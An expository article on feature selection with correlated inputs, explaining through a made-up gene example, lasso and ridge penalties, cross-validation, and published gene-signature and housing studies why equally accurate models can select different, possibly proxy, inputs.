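# Why predictive accuracy is a poor guide to feature selection when inputs are correlated

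## What it means to select inputs, and how prediction error is measured

Feature selection means choosing which measured quantities a model should use to predict an outcome. The literature calls these quantities features, variables or predictors interchangeably, and here they are all called inputs. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes cancer studies with 6,000 to 60,000 gene measurements per patient and usually fewer than 100 patients. It gives three reasons for selecting inputs: to predict better, to predict faster and more cheaply, and to understand the process that produced the data. Most people judge a selection by how well the resulting model predicts. This suits the first reason, but it suits the third much less well when the inputs are correlated.

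In a made-up example, gene A raises the level of a disease marker in the blood. Gene B has no effect on the marker, but the same regulating protein switches on both genes, so their activities rise and fall together almost perfectly. Lab A fits a model that predicts the marker from gene A. Lab B never considers gene A and fits a model on gene B. The two models predict the marker in new patients about equally well, so comparing their accuracy gives almost no help to someone looking for a drug target, who needs to know which gene affects the marker.

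### Measuring prediction error

Both labs use a linear model, which predicts the outcome y as a weighted sum of the inputs:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + e

The weights β are the coefficients, and e is an error term for whatever the inputs leave unexplained. Suppose each gene's activity has variance 1, and the marker equals gene A's activity plus random noise, also of variance 1, that is unrelated to either gene. The correlation between two quantities is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose the correlation between the two genes' activities is 0.99.

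The mean squared error of a model is the average of the squared differences between its predictions and the outcomes. Lab A's best model predicts everything except the noise, so its error is 1.00. Lab B's best model puts a coefficient of 0.99 on gene B and has an error of 1.02. R-squared is the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, which equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to that variance. The marker's variance is 2, so the two models explain 50% and 49% of it.

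In practice, labs have to estimate these values. The error on the data used for fitting is a poor estimate because a model can adapt to the noise in those data. With more inputs than observations, a linear model can usually fit the data with no error. The simplest remedy is held-out validation, which means fitting the model on one part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. K-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of a small sample. The analyst splits the observations at random into K groups, often five or ten, fits the model on all groups but one, and records the errors on the group left out. The analyst repeats this until each group has been left out once, then averages all the errors to get the estimate. Here, "validation error" means either kind of estimate.

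Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least squares (a linear model fitted by minimising squared error alone), cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted on other samples of the same size from the same population, and does not track the error of the model in hand. They also found that the usual confidence intervals around the estimate are too narrow. Each observation is used for both fitting and testing, so the errors in different groups are correlated, and the standard formula ignores that. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

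Comparing two models on the same test data is easier than estimating the error of either, because much of the noise affects both and cancels out. But the gap between the two labs' models is only 0.02, and with 100 test patients and normally distributed noise, the standard error of that gap is about 0.03, so Lab B's model would come out ahead quite often.

### Relevant, correlated, useful, causal

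*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) defines relevance without depending on any particular model. An input is irrelevant ("null" in the paper) if the outcome is independent of it conditional on all the other inputs, and relevant otherwise. *Gene Hunting with Knockoffs for Hidden Markov Models* (2017) describes an irrelevant input as one with "no predictive power whatsoever" once the other inputs are taken into account. In a linear model with normal noise, the relevant inputs are those whose true coefficient is not zero, provided that no input is an exact function of the others.

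Gene B is irrelevant by this definition. Once a patient's gene A activity is known, gene B adds no information about the marker, because the marker's remaining variation is noise. Gene B is a proxy, meaning that it predicts the marker only because it is correlated with a relevant input. Relevance also depends on which inputs are listed. In Lab B's data, which lack gene A, gene B is relevant, and no analysis of those data alone could show that it is a proxy.

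The definition needs its proviso about exact functions. Candès and colleagues take two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, add a third equal to X₁ − X₂, and let the outcome depend on X₁ + X₂. Any one of the three can be computed from the other two, so none adds information once the others are known, and the definition makes all three irrelevant even though together they matter. With even a little noise added to the third input, X₁ and X₂ are relevant and the third is not. Earlier, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) addressed the problem in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* by splitting relevance into two degrees. An input is strongly relevant if removing it always loses information, which is the sense of "relevant" used here. A weakly relevant input adds information to some subsets of the other inputs but not to all of them together, as with each of two identical copies of an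 informative input.

Relevance is different from correlation with the outcome. Gene B has a correlation of 0.70 with the marker but is irrelevant. An input can also be relevant without being correlated with the outcome. Candès and colleagues give an example with two fair coin flips, where the outcome equals 1 when exactly one lands heads. Given either flip alone, the outcome still has a 50% chance of being 1, so neither flip is correlated with it. Together the flips determine the outcome, and both are relevant. Screening inputs one at a time would discard both.

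Whether an input is useful for prediction is a separate question from whether it is relevant, because usefulness depends on the kind of model. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, take three yes/no inputs, with all eight combinations equally likely, and an outcome that is "yes" when X₁ and X₂ are both "yes" or when X₃ is "yes". All three inputs are relevant. But if the model can only join inputs with "and", the best one uses X₃ alone and is right in seven cases of eight, while "X₁ and X₃" is right in only five. An irrelevant input can also help. A column in which every entry is 1 carries no information, but a classifier whose threshold is fixed at zero needs it to shift its cut-off. Kohavi and John think such cases are rare and that irrelevant inputs should generally be removed, since keeping them can increase error. On an artificial problem with three relevant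 and three irrelevant inputs, a standard decision-tree program built a tree in which five of the fifteen tests used irrelevant inputs. Its error was 24.3%, against 11.1% when it received only the relevant ones. Accuracy therefore gives some information about relevance, but it is harder to tell how much when a proxy predicts nearly as well as the input it stands in for.

A relevant input is not always a cause. The textbook *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* fits the reported crime rate in 50 American cities to five inputs: police funding per resident and four measures of education. Each extra dollar of funding per resident goes with about 11 more reported crimes per million people. This estimate is 3.6 times its standard error, while none of the other four exceeds its own standard error. The money probably goes where crime is high, as the book also suggests, rather than causing the crime.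 A cause can also be irrelevant. In the gene example, the regulating protein raises the marker only through gene A, so it adds nothing once gene A is on the list.

### The lasso

A list of p inputs has 2ᵖ possible selections. For five inputs that makes 32, and for forty it is about a trillion, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a method that fits the model and selects the inputs in one step. In its most common form the lasso chooses the coefficients that minimise

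(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where N is the number of observations. The first part is half the mean squared error on the data used for fitting. The second part charges for the sum of the absolute coefficients, and λ, the penalty strength, sets the price. The analyst first rescales the inputs to a common variance, since otherwise a length in feet and the same length in metres would pay different prices.

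The lasso penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. With a single rescaled input, the lasso moves the ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if it gets there. With λ at 0.20, a coefficient of 0.70 becomes 0.50, and a coefficient of 0.15 becomes 0. Ridge regression, an older method that penalizes squared coefficients, shrinks them in proportion instead, so they practically never reach zero. With many inputs, a standard algorithm applies the lasso rule to each input in turn, using only the part of the outcome that the other inputs have not yet explained, and repeats until nothing changes. When inputs are correlated, whatever one of them explains is therefore no longer left for the next to explain.

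The selected inputs are those with nonzero lasso coefficients. In Tibshirani's prostate cancer data, the inputs were eight clinical measures and the outcome was the blood level of prostate-specific antigen. The lasso kept three inputs: tumour volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles.

A large λ selects few inputs and can miss real signal, while a small one selects many and fits noise. The usual procedure, and the default in Stata's *lasso* command, is to compute the cross-validation error for a grid of values and choose the value with the lowest error. For the crime data, tenfold cross-validation picks a model with three inputs. *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* also reports a popular alternative, the one-standard-error rule, which chooses the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. That rule keeps a single input. With only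 50 cities, the standard errors are large, so the cross-validation error gives little reason to prefer one model to the other.

A method has selection consistency if the probability that it selects exactly the relevant inputs tends to one as the sample grows. Coefficients can converge to their true values without selection consistency. Suppose that an irrelevant input gets a coefficient of 0.1 with a hundred observations, 0.01 with ten thousand, and so on. The estimate converges to the correct value, zero, but the selection is wrong at every sample size because the input is still included. *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the validity of Bootstrap* (2025) proves that the cross-validated lasso has consistent coefficients but not consistent selection.

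### When a wrong selection matters

When the only goal is prediction, it often does not matter whether the selected inputs are causes or proxies. *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* describes a lasso classifier for 15 types of cancer, fitted to data on 4,718 genes from 349 patients. It kept 254 genes and had a cross-validated error rate of about 10%, against 13% for a standard classifier that used every gene. Some of the 254 genes may well be proxies that play no part in the disease, but this does not make the predictions worse for a clinic that only wants to know the type of cancer, as long as future patients resemble the earlier ones.

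But if a drug company reads Lab B's model and develops a drug that blocks gene B, the marker will not change. Guyon and Elisseeff mention that gene rankings are used to find drug leads, and note that checking each lead takes a lot of laboratory work. Geneticists sometimes reply that a proxy is still useful, because correlated genetic variants tend to be close together on the genome, so the proxy indicates the right region. Candès and colleagues agree, but object that the finding is then a region while the reported false discovery rate is still calculated for single variants, which can make the result completely misleading.

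The same problem affects explanations. Suppose a bank has two equally accurate models for loan applications, one based on income and the other on postcode. Both may refuse the same applicant, but the reason the bank gives, and its advice about what to change, will depend on which model it happened to keep.

The selection also determines what people keep measuring, so each irrelevant input means paying for a useless test for every new patient. Choosing the smallest selection doesn't by itself keep irrelevant inputs out. Kohavi and John note that an algorithm looking for the fewest inputs that fully determine a diagnosis in the training data will choose the patient's social security number, if the data include it. The number is unique to each patient, so it fits every past case but doesn't help diagnose new patients.

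If a new treatment makes gene B's activity vary independently of gene A's, with the same spread as before, Lab B's model still multiplies gene B's activity by 0.99, and its mean squared error rises from 1.02 to 2.98. Predicting the average marker level for every patient, without measuring any gene, would give an error of 2.00. Lab A's model stays at 1.00. Lab B could not have foreseen this difference from the original validation errors.

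## Cases where equally accurate models chose different inputs

The two labs in the gene example are made up, but researchers have repeatedly found the same thing with real data: models that use different inputs can be nearly equally accurate. Many of these cases come from cancer research, where a data set covers thousands of genes and the activity of large groups of them rises and falls together.

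### Ten thousand models of one data set

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples. Each model uses the activities of the 1,000 genes that vary most between samples to classify a sample as tumour or as normal tissue from next to a tumour. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear model does, and then converts it into a probability. The data contain 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal ones. Bensmail split the samples at random into training and test sets 100 times and, on each split, fitted 100 models that differed only in penalty strength, which ranged over a factor of a million.

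Every model uses the ridge penalty, which keeps all 1,000 genes, so a selection here means the 50 genes that contribute most to a model's predictions. Bensmail measured the contributions with two common tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a model's output for one patient among the inputs. For a logistic regression, its usual form gives each gene a share equal to the gene's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. LIME changes a patient's values at random many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. For every model in a split, Bensmail averaged the contributions over the same 200 hard-to-classify test patients.

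On average the models classified 98.4% of the test samples correctly. Bensmail sorted the 100 models of each split into two groups by the similarity of their LIME contributions, and in 98 of the 100 splits a single cutoff in penalty strength separated the groups exactly. The strongly penalised group was more accurate by 0.21 percentage points, and models from different groups gave the same answer 99% of the time. But the gene HMGCS2 was in the strongly penalised group's top 50 in 73 splits and in the weakly penalised group's top 50 in none. The gene CCK was in the strongly penalised group's top 50 in 2 splits and in the weakly penalised group's in 87. The groups are the two ends of a gradual change, and they shared about two thirds of their top 50 genes.

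Differences between patients cannot explain this, because all the models in a split were trained on the same patients. Chance in the fitting cannot explain it either, because a ridge-penalised logistic regression has only one best solution for given data and a given penalty.

Bensmail counts models as equally accurate if they are within one percentage point of each other, a tolerance taken from earlier work. That is generous when the average error is only 1.6%. A gap of 0.21 points is about one mistake in eight, and the strongly penalised group was more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. An analyst who tuned strictly for accuracy might therefore choose a strongly penalised model most of the time, though Bensmail did not measure how often. Common practice can easily lead to a weakly penalised model instead. The default penalty in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, falls in the weakly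 penalised group in every split, and the library's automatic search covers both groups. One fixed value that other researchers have used in a published method for finding marker genes falls in the strongly penalised group in 26 splits and the weakly penalised group in the other 74.

### Averaging over many models

Analysts who know that single models are unstable often average gene contributions over many models and publish the top genes as a panel. Bensmail simulated 50 such analysts. Each picked ten of the splits at random and, in each split, took ten models with penalties spaced evenly on a log scale over a thousandfold range. Each then scaled the 100 lists of contributions to the same overall size, averaged them, and reported the 50 genes with the largest averages.

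A typical panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest of the 100 models averaged to produce it. Each of those models has a known accuracy, but none contained all 50 genes. For 43 of the 50 analysts, the panel covered the typical genes of both groups more fully than any model they had averaged.

HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 panels. It matters most at the strongest penalties, and only one of the ten penalties in the analysts' range was that strong, so the other nine lowered its average. It is a poor gene to leave out, because independent studies have found less of its protein in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue. In Bensmail's data, its activity was clearly lower in tumours at 24 of the 30 hospitals and other collection sites with enough samples to compare, and clearly higher at only two.

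Bensmail then kept the width of the range fixed and moved its middle. The software expresses the penalty as a number C, the inverse of penalty strength, so a small C means a strong penalty. Eleven genes were characteristic of the strongest penalties alone, and four were characteristic of weak penalties alone. The share of each set that reached the average panel depended on where the range sat:

| Middle of the range (C) | Strong-penalty genes in the panel (of 11) | Weak-penalty genes in the panel (of 4) |
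|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 100% |

The models behind the top and bottom rows differ in average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. Bensmail also simulated researchers who take ten candidate genes from their panel into the laboratory. Few papers would report the range as more than a tuning detail, but with ranges centred at 0.01 and at 10, two shortlists from the same patients shared 6.8 genes on average. If the researchers first removed the 25 genes that both groups of models share, on the grounds that these were already known, the shortlists shared only 2.4.

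A popular alternative keeps only the genes that recur in most of the models. When Bensmail required a gene to rank in the top 50 in at least 70% of an analyst's models, the panel shrank to 24 genes. There was always a fitted model that contained all 24, but none of the eleven strong-penalty genes were kept. The rule drops any gene that matters only at penalties the analyst rarely tried.

### Refitting a published analysis

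These experiments kept the patients the same and changed the penalty. Bensmail also tried the reverse on a real analysis, published by Lewis and Kemp in 2021, that predicts from gene activity whether a tumour will resist radiation. Bensmail rebuilt the dataset of 915 tumours and 22,835 genes, refitted the workflow on 20 random resamples of the tumours, and tested each refit on the 183 tumours left out.

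The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen resistant tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen sensitive one. A coin flip gets 0.5. The refits averaged 0.813, against 0.85 in the original publication. Two refits had about nine of their top 50 genes in common. When Bensmail averaged the contributions over all 20 refits and took the top 50, the closest refit contained 23 of them. A gene on that panel was in the top 50 of 7.4 refits on average, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20. (Bensmail built this panel from the refits, and it is not the one Lewis and Kemp published.)

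Each refit had its own test patients, so Bensmail checked whether the disagreement came from explaining different people. The contributions of two refits, computed on the same 40 patients, disagreed as much as before. One refit explained on two separate sets of 40 patients gave almost the same genes both times. A second version of the data, which another group had processed independently, gave the same result.

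Compared with the tumour classifier, this case shows more disagreement over inputs, but the models were less equal in accuracy. The AUROC ranged from 0.745 to 0.883 across the refits. Part of that spread must be noise, because there were only 183 test tumours, but some refits may really have been better than others.

### Neural networks and boosted trees

Bensmail fitted two other kinds of model to the tumour classification data, changing only the random seed that controls the randomness in fitting. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave nearly the same contributions every time. Most of the neural networks also agreed. But in 79 of the 100 splits, between two and seven of the 100 networks had SHAP contributions that were mostly opposite in sign to the others', though these networks were just as accurate. The reversal may be partly an artefact, because Bensmail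 applied SHAP to one of the network's two raw outputs, and shifting both outputs together doesn't change any prediction. No such group appeared with LIME, which works on the predicted probability.

This comparison does not show that boosted trees are immune to the problem, because Bensmail varied the penalty for the logistic regressions, which is a large change, but only the seed for the trees, which is a small one. The trees regularly gave high ranks to 13 of the 16 genes most typical of strongly penalised logistic regression, and to neither of the two most typical of weak penalties. Agreement between such different kinds of model is some evidence that the selection of the strong-penalty genes is more than a side effect of the ridge penalty, though Bensmail notes that it does not make them biologically correct.

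Bensmail suspects that correlation between genes causes the disagreement, since correlated inputs can stand in for each other, and tested this in two ways. In artificial data with two copies of one informative input, some models put nearly all the contribution on one copy, some put nearly all of it on the other, and others split it in various ways. In the real data, Bensmail replaced the genes with 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of all the genes. The disagreement almost disappeared, and accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points. This fits the correlation explanation but does not settle it, because compressing 1,000 genes into 100 components also discards information, which alone could have made the models more alike.

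### Breast cancer signatures

In the 2000s, research groups published prognostic signatures for breast cancer, lists of genes whose activity in a tumour predicts whether the cancer will return. Signatures from different groups had almost no genes in common. Ein-Dor and colleagues drew eight separate signatures from a single data set, all about equally good at predicting. This showed that signatures could differ even without differences in patients or measuring equipment, which had seemed the obvious explanation.

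Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy of a prognostic gene signature*, pooled eight data sets from the same type of gene chip, covering 1,372 patients. Kim drew random groups of patients and, for each group, listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival without relapse or spread. On average, two lists shared 1.33% of their genes when each group had 100 patients and 16.56% when each had 600. The overlap would probably be lower between two studies of 600 patients each with no patients in common, since two random groups of 600 out of 1,372 share about 260 patients.

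Predictions agreed at much smaller sample sizes than the gene lists did. Kim set aside 100 test patients, trained classifiers on different random groups of the remaining patients, and compared their predictions of who would relapse within five years. Classifiers trained on 100 patients agreed on 83.3% of the test patients, and those trained on 300 agreed on 94.61%. The results for genes and predictions are not directly comparable, because Kim chose the classifiers' genes by a significance threshold instead of taking the top 100. But the difference between 16.56% agreement on genes and 94.61% agreement on predictions is too large for that to explain much of it.

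None of the classifiers was very accurate, with a best average error of 34.66% when guessing would give 50%. If two classifiers each err on 35% of patients and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on about 55% of patients. Kim's agreed on far more, so they were mostly wrong about the same patients. The different gene lists apparently carried much the same information. Kim concluded that a few hundred patients are enough to build a classifier that others would reproduce, while a reproducible gene list needs thousands. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany had earlier estimated that gene lists would share half their genes only with 2,000 to 3,000 patients.

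*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) helped clarify what that shared information might be. Venet and colleagues first tested signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells and one from the brains of mice that had lost fights. These two were significantly associated with survival in 295 Dutch breast cancer patients. The researchers then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Only 18 were more strongly associated with survival than 95% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. In a second group of patients, about 30% of the signatures beat 95% of their random sets.

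Random genes predict survival because so many genes track how fast the tumour's cells are dividing. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from the 1% of genes whose activity most closely followed PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, in normal tissue. In the breast tumours, 58% of the genes on the chip were correlated with this index, so any long list of genes is almost certain to include proxies for cell division. More than 90% of the random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors of survival at the 5% level. When they removed the index's influence from the data, most of the signatures lost most of their association with survival.

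Venet and colleagues measured strength of association, which is not quite the same as accuracy. They also scored every signature by one uniform method instead of its own published formula. This could have underestimated signatures whose value lies in their particular weights, although the uniform method did confirm the association with survival for 42 of the 47. Even with these caveats, a researcher who finds that a set of stem cell genes predicts survival has learned very little about whether stem cells matter in breast cancer, because most sets of genes would also have predicted survival.

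### Different genes, same biology?

Defenders of the signatures reasonably replied that if genes work in groups, two lists with no genes in common could still describe the same biological process, which might be what matters. Huang, Murphy and Xu (2018) tested this on 33 signatures in *Genes and functions from breast cancer signatures*. Of the 1,895 distinct genes in the signatures, 238 (13%) were in more than one. They then looked up which biological processes came up in each list more often than expected. Of the 988 distinct process terms they found, 429 (43%) came up for more than one signature. Most of the common ones concerned cell division.

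The comparison is less convincing than it looks because a process term can cover hundreds of genes, so two lists can easily hit the same term without sharing a gene. Even random lists would sometimes do so, and Huang and colleagues did not calculate how often. They also accepted any term with a p-value below 0.1, which lets in many false positives when many terms are tested.

Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the …*, had already criticised earlier studies for this kind of leniency and done the calculation more strictly. They took two well-known signatures, of 70 and 76 genes, which had only one gene in common. The developers of both had picked genes mainly by statistical association with outcome. After controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the reported processes), Drier and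 Domany found only one process that came up for both lists, DNA replication, and only when they tolerated a rate of 31%.

They also ran a more lenient test, without correction, and found 18 shared processes with p-values below 0.05, most of them related to cell division. Only 1.5% of 5,000 pairs of random gene lists shared as many, so the two signatures do have some biology in common. Drier and Domany then removed every gene whose activity was correlated at 0.5 or more with a known marker of cell division. One or two shared processes remained, and pairs of random lists shared at least that many more than half the time.

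So far, the evidence supports the defenders only on cell division. This fits the result of Venet and colleagues and the data of Huang and colleagues, in which the cell-division marker MKI67 appeared in eight signatures, more than any other gene. Doctors knew long before gene chips that fast-dividing tumours are more dangerous.

The negative part of this result is less certain, because shared processes are hard to detect in short gene lists. When Bensmail planted 30 related genes in a 50-gene panel from the tumour data, a standard test found them easily, but it missed a planted group of eight. The refits of the radiation analysis are a fairer trial, since they came from one workflow and one set of tumours, and the test compared them with all 22,835 genes. Half of the 20 refits had no overrepresented process, and no process was overrepresented in more than two of them. When Bensmail lengthened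 the lists to 500 genes, one process was overrepresented in all 20 refits, but the processes that recurred were broad ones involved in the basic upkeep of any cell.

Even a complete success for the defenders would not tell a drug company which gene to block.

### House values

The logistic regressions in Bensmail's main experiment kept all 1,000 genes, so they differed in how they ranked the genes. The lasso, however, can drop an input altogether. In *Machine Learning*, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) predicted the logarithm of a home's value from 150 inputs describing the home and its location, using 51,808 owner-occupied homes in the 2011 American Housing Survey. They fitted the models on 10,000 homes and tested them on the other 41,808. On the test homes, the lasso explained 43.3% of the variance, ordinary least squares with all the inputs explained 41.7%, and a random forest, which averages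 many decision trees, explained 45.5%.

Mullainathan and Spiess first chose the lasso penalty that predicted best when they fitted the model to a random tenth of the homes and tested it on the rest. They then randomly divided all the homes into ten parts of about 5,200 and fitted the lasso to each part with that penalty. The inputs with nonzero coefficients changed from part to part. Tuning could not have caused this because the penalty was fixed, and they report similar results when they tuned again within each part. Bensmail's main experiment changed the penalty and kept the data fixed, so changing either the data or the penalty can alter which inputs are selected.

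The online appendix does not give the accuracy of each of the ten models. They should predict about equally well, since the parts are random samples of one survey and the penalty is the same, but this is an inference from the design.

In the appendix, Mullainathan and Spiess also recommend adding coarse versions of detailed inputs, such as the region of the country alongside the state, even though the state already determines the region. This makes sense for prediction, because a penalised model can then capture a regional difference with one coefficient instead of a dozen. But it makes selection less reliable, because the lasso now has two ways to describe the same location, and small differences in the data can decide which one it uses. Mullainathan and Spiess note that machine learning is about prediction, while many questions in economics are about estimating parameters. An economist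 who reads a zero coefficient as proof that an input has no bearing on house prices is confusing prediction with parameter estimation.

### Disagreement is not proof of error

In each of these cases, using a different penalty, a different group of patients or a different part of the same survey changed the selected inputs far more than the predictions. We can't tell how many of the selected inputs were wrong, because nobody knows which genes are relevant to breast cancer relapse or which inputs are relevant to house prices.

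Low overlap between gene lists does not show that any of them is wrong. Suppose 2,000 genes each carried a little separate information about relapse. Two labs that each reported 100 of them at random would have five in common on average, and every gene on both lists would be relevant. Venet and colleagues make this explanation hard to believe for breast cancer, because so much of the signal is related to cell division, but they did not rule out separate information for any particular gene. High overlap can also mislead, because labs that all measured gene B but not gene A would agree on the wrong gene.

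## Why exchanging one correlated input for another barely changes the error

In a made-up linear model, the analyst knows the true coefficients, unlike in the tumour or housing data, and so can calculate exactly how much error a wrong selection adds.

### The cost of wrong coefficients

Take a linear model in which every input has mean zero, β₀ is zero, and the noise e has variance σ² and is unrelated to the inputs. An analyst predicts with coefficients b₁, …, bₚ instead of the true ones. With bᵀx as shorthand for the weighted sum b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ, the prediction misses the outcome by

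y − bᵀx = e − (b − β)ᵀx

Squaring this and averaging over the population leaves two terms. The average of e² is σ², the product of e and the inputs averages to zero, and the average square of (b − β)ᵀx is its variance:

mean squared error = σ² + (b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β)

Here Σ is the p-by-p covariance matrix of the inputs, with each input's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. No linear model can have an error below σ², so the second term is all the error added by using the wrong coefficients.

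That cost depends on the correlations as well as on the size of the mistakes. Take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and call the mistakes in their coefficients d₁ and d₂. The extra error is then

d₁² + d₂² + 2ρd₁d₂ = ½(1 + ρ)(d₁ + d₂)² + ½(1 − ρ)(d₁ − d₂)²

The first term on the right is the error from getting the sum of the coefficients wrong, and the second is the error from moving weight from one input to the other. When ρ is 0.95, the error rises by 0.975 if both coefficients are 0.5 too high, but by only 0.025 if one is 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low. Moving weight between the inputs changes each prediction by a multiple of x₁ − x₂, which is close to zero in almost every case when the inputs are strongly correlated.

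The numbers 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ are the eigenvalues of Σ. A covariance matrix of p inputs has p eigenvalues, one for each of p perpendicular directions in which the coefficients can move. Each eigenvalue determines how much the error rises when the coefficients move away from their best values in that direction. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, call the directions with tiny eigenvalues "soft modes", after the physics term for motions that take almost no energy. They studied two physics datasets. The first is used to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from 81 measures, nearly all of them summaries of the properties of its chemical elements. The second is used to predict how far particles move in a simulated glass-forming liquid from 60 measures of their surroundings. In the superconductor data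 the largest eigenvalue is 31.5 and the smallest about 0.00005, so a change of the same size raises the error over 600,000 times more in one direction than in the other. In the glass data the smallest eigenvalue is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is effectively zero.

Sharma and colleagues fitted ordinary least squares to 500 resamples of each dataset, with ten observations per input. The models predicted well, but the coefficients varied between resamples by about their average size or more. With 200 observations per input, the coefficients were much steadier, and the superconductor model explained 73.5% of the variance in test data. Yet the mean and the geometric mean of a material's atomic masses, which are nearly identical, still got coefficients of opposite sign. Those signs may be accurate, since the best linear prediction can use the small difference between the two means, but they don't show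 that heavier atoms raise the temperature by one measure and lower it by the other.

Ridge regression adds its penalty strength to every eigenvalue, which constrains the coefficients in every direction, and it made them considerably more stable. But the analyst's choice of penalty then determines the coefficients in directions where the data barely constrain them. Sharma and colleagues note that changing the penalty can drastically change the pattern of coefficients while barely affecting accuracy, as happened in Bensmail's tumour classifiers.

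### The price of an exchange

Now let only x₁ matter, so that y = βx₁ + e, and let x₂ be a proxy that has correlation ρ with x₁. A model that uses x₂ alone, with coefficient c, makes the mistakes d₁ = −β and d₂ = c. Its extra error is β² + c² − 2ρβc, which is smallest when c = ρβ. What remains is

β²(1 − ρ²)

With β = 1, noise variance 1 and ρ = 0.95, exchanging x₁ for x₂ raises the error from 1 to 1.0975. At ρ = 0.99 the error is 1.02, as for Lab B's model. The increase is also proportional to the square of the coefficient, so replacing a weak input raises the error least. If β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.99, the exchange adds 0.0008 to the error.

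The formula has the same form when there are more inputs. If an analyst drops input j and readjusts all the other coefficients, the error rises by βⱼ²(1 − Rⱼ²), where Rⱼ² is the share of that input's variance that the other inputs jointly explain. The quantity 1/(1 − Rⱼ²) is called the variance inflation factor, because correlation with the other inputs multiplies the variance of the least-squares coefficient by this amount. For a given true coefficient, then, the inputs whose removal raises the error least are also the ones whose coefficients are estimated least precisely. A common rule of thumb treats a factor above 10 as severe, and two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 have a factor of 10.3. In the superconductor data, one measure of atomic radius has a factor of around 10,000 and also one of the largest coefficients in the model. With the outcome rescaled to variance 1, dropping an input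 with that factor and a coefficient of 1 would raise the error by 0.0001.

An input can be replaceable even when it is not highly correlated with any other single input. *On the prediction performance of the Lasso* (Dalalyan, Hebiri and Lederer, 2014) constructs a dataset whose inputs come in pairs, with the same sum for every pair in each observation. The outcome depends on the sum of one pair, so any other pair predicts it exactly as well. With 200 observations there are 19 such pairs, yet no two inputs have a correlation much above 0.5. Checking the correlation table for values near 1 would therefore not reveal that the pairs are interchangeable.

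### How many test cases it takes to see the difference

A gap of 0.0975 looks easy enough to detect. Suppose the analyst compares the x₁ model with the x₂ model on n new cases, and gives each its best coefficient. The x₁ model misses each outcome by e. The x₂ model misses it by e + u, where u = βx₁ − ρβx₂ is the difference between the two predictions. The difference in squared error is therefore

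(e + u)² − e² = 2eu + u²

Its average is the variance of u, which is the exchange price β²(1 − ρ²). Call this δ. If the inputs and the noise are normally distributed, the difference has variance 4σ²δ + 2δ², and the standard error of its average over n cases is √((4σ²δ + 2δ²)/n). Setting δ equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 16σ²/δ + 8

| Coefficient β | Correlation ρ | Extra error δ | Test cases needed (σ² = 1) |
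|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0975 | 172 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0199 | 812 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.0039 | about 4,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.0008 | about 20,100 |

The third row corresponds to the two labs and their genes. The last row is closer to much of genetics, where many inputs each have a small effect.

At that sample size, the expected gap is only two standard errors. The x₁ model will have the lower test error about 98% of the time, but an analyst who requires an observed gap of two standard errors will see one only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many cases.

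In practice, both models also have errors from fitting, which the formula leaves out. The results of neural networks also vary with the random seed. In medical imaging, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of papers on image classification, and 53% of those on outlining structures in images, had a more than 5% risk of falsely claiming that their model beat another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds to that calculation the variance between training runs that differ only in their seeds. Its simulations show that papers then need more evidence to claim that one model is better than another.

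### Searching among many candidates

Suppose the data contain 50 proxies instead of one, each with a correlation of 0.95 with x₁, and that they deviate from x₁ independently of one another. With 172 test cases, any particular proxy has only about a 2% chance of having a lower error than x₁. But in more than half of all test sets, at least one of the 50 will have a lower error, and an analyst who picks the input with the lowest error will choose a proxy over x₁. Reducing the chance that any of the 50 does so to about 2% takes around 470 test cases.

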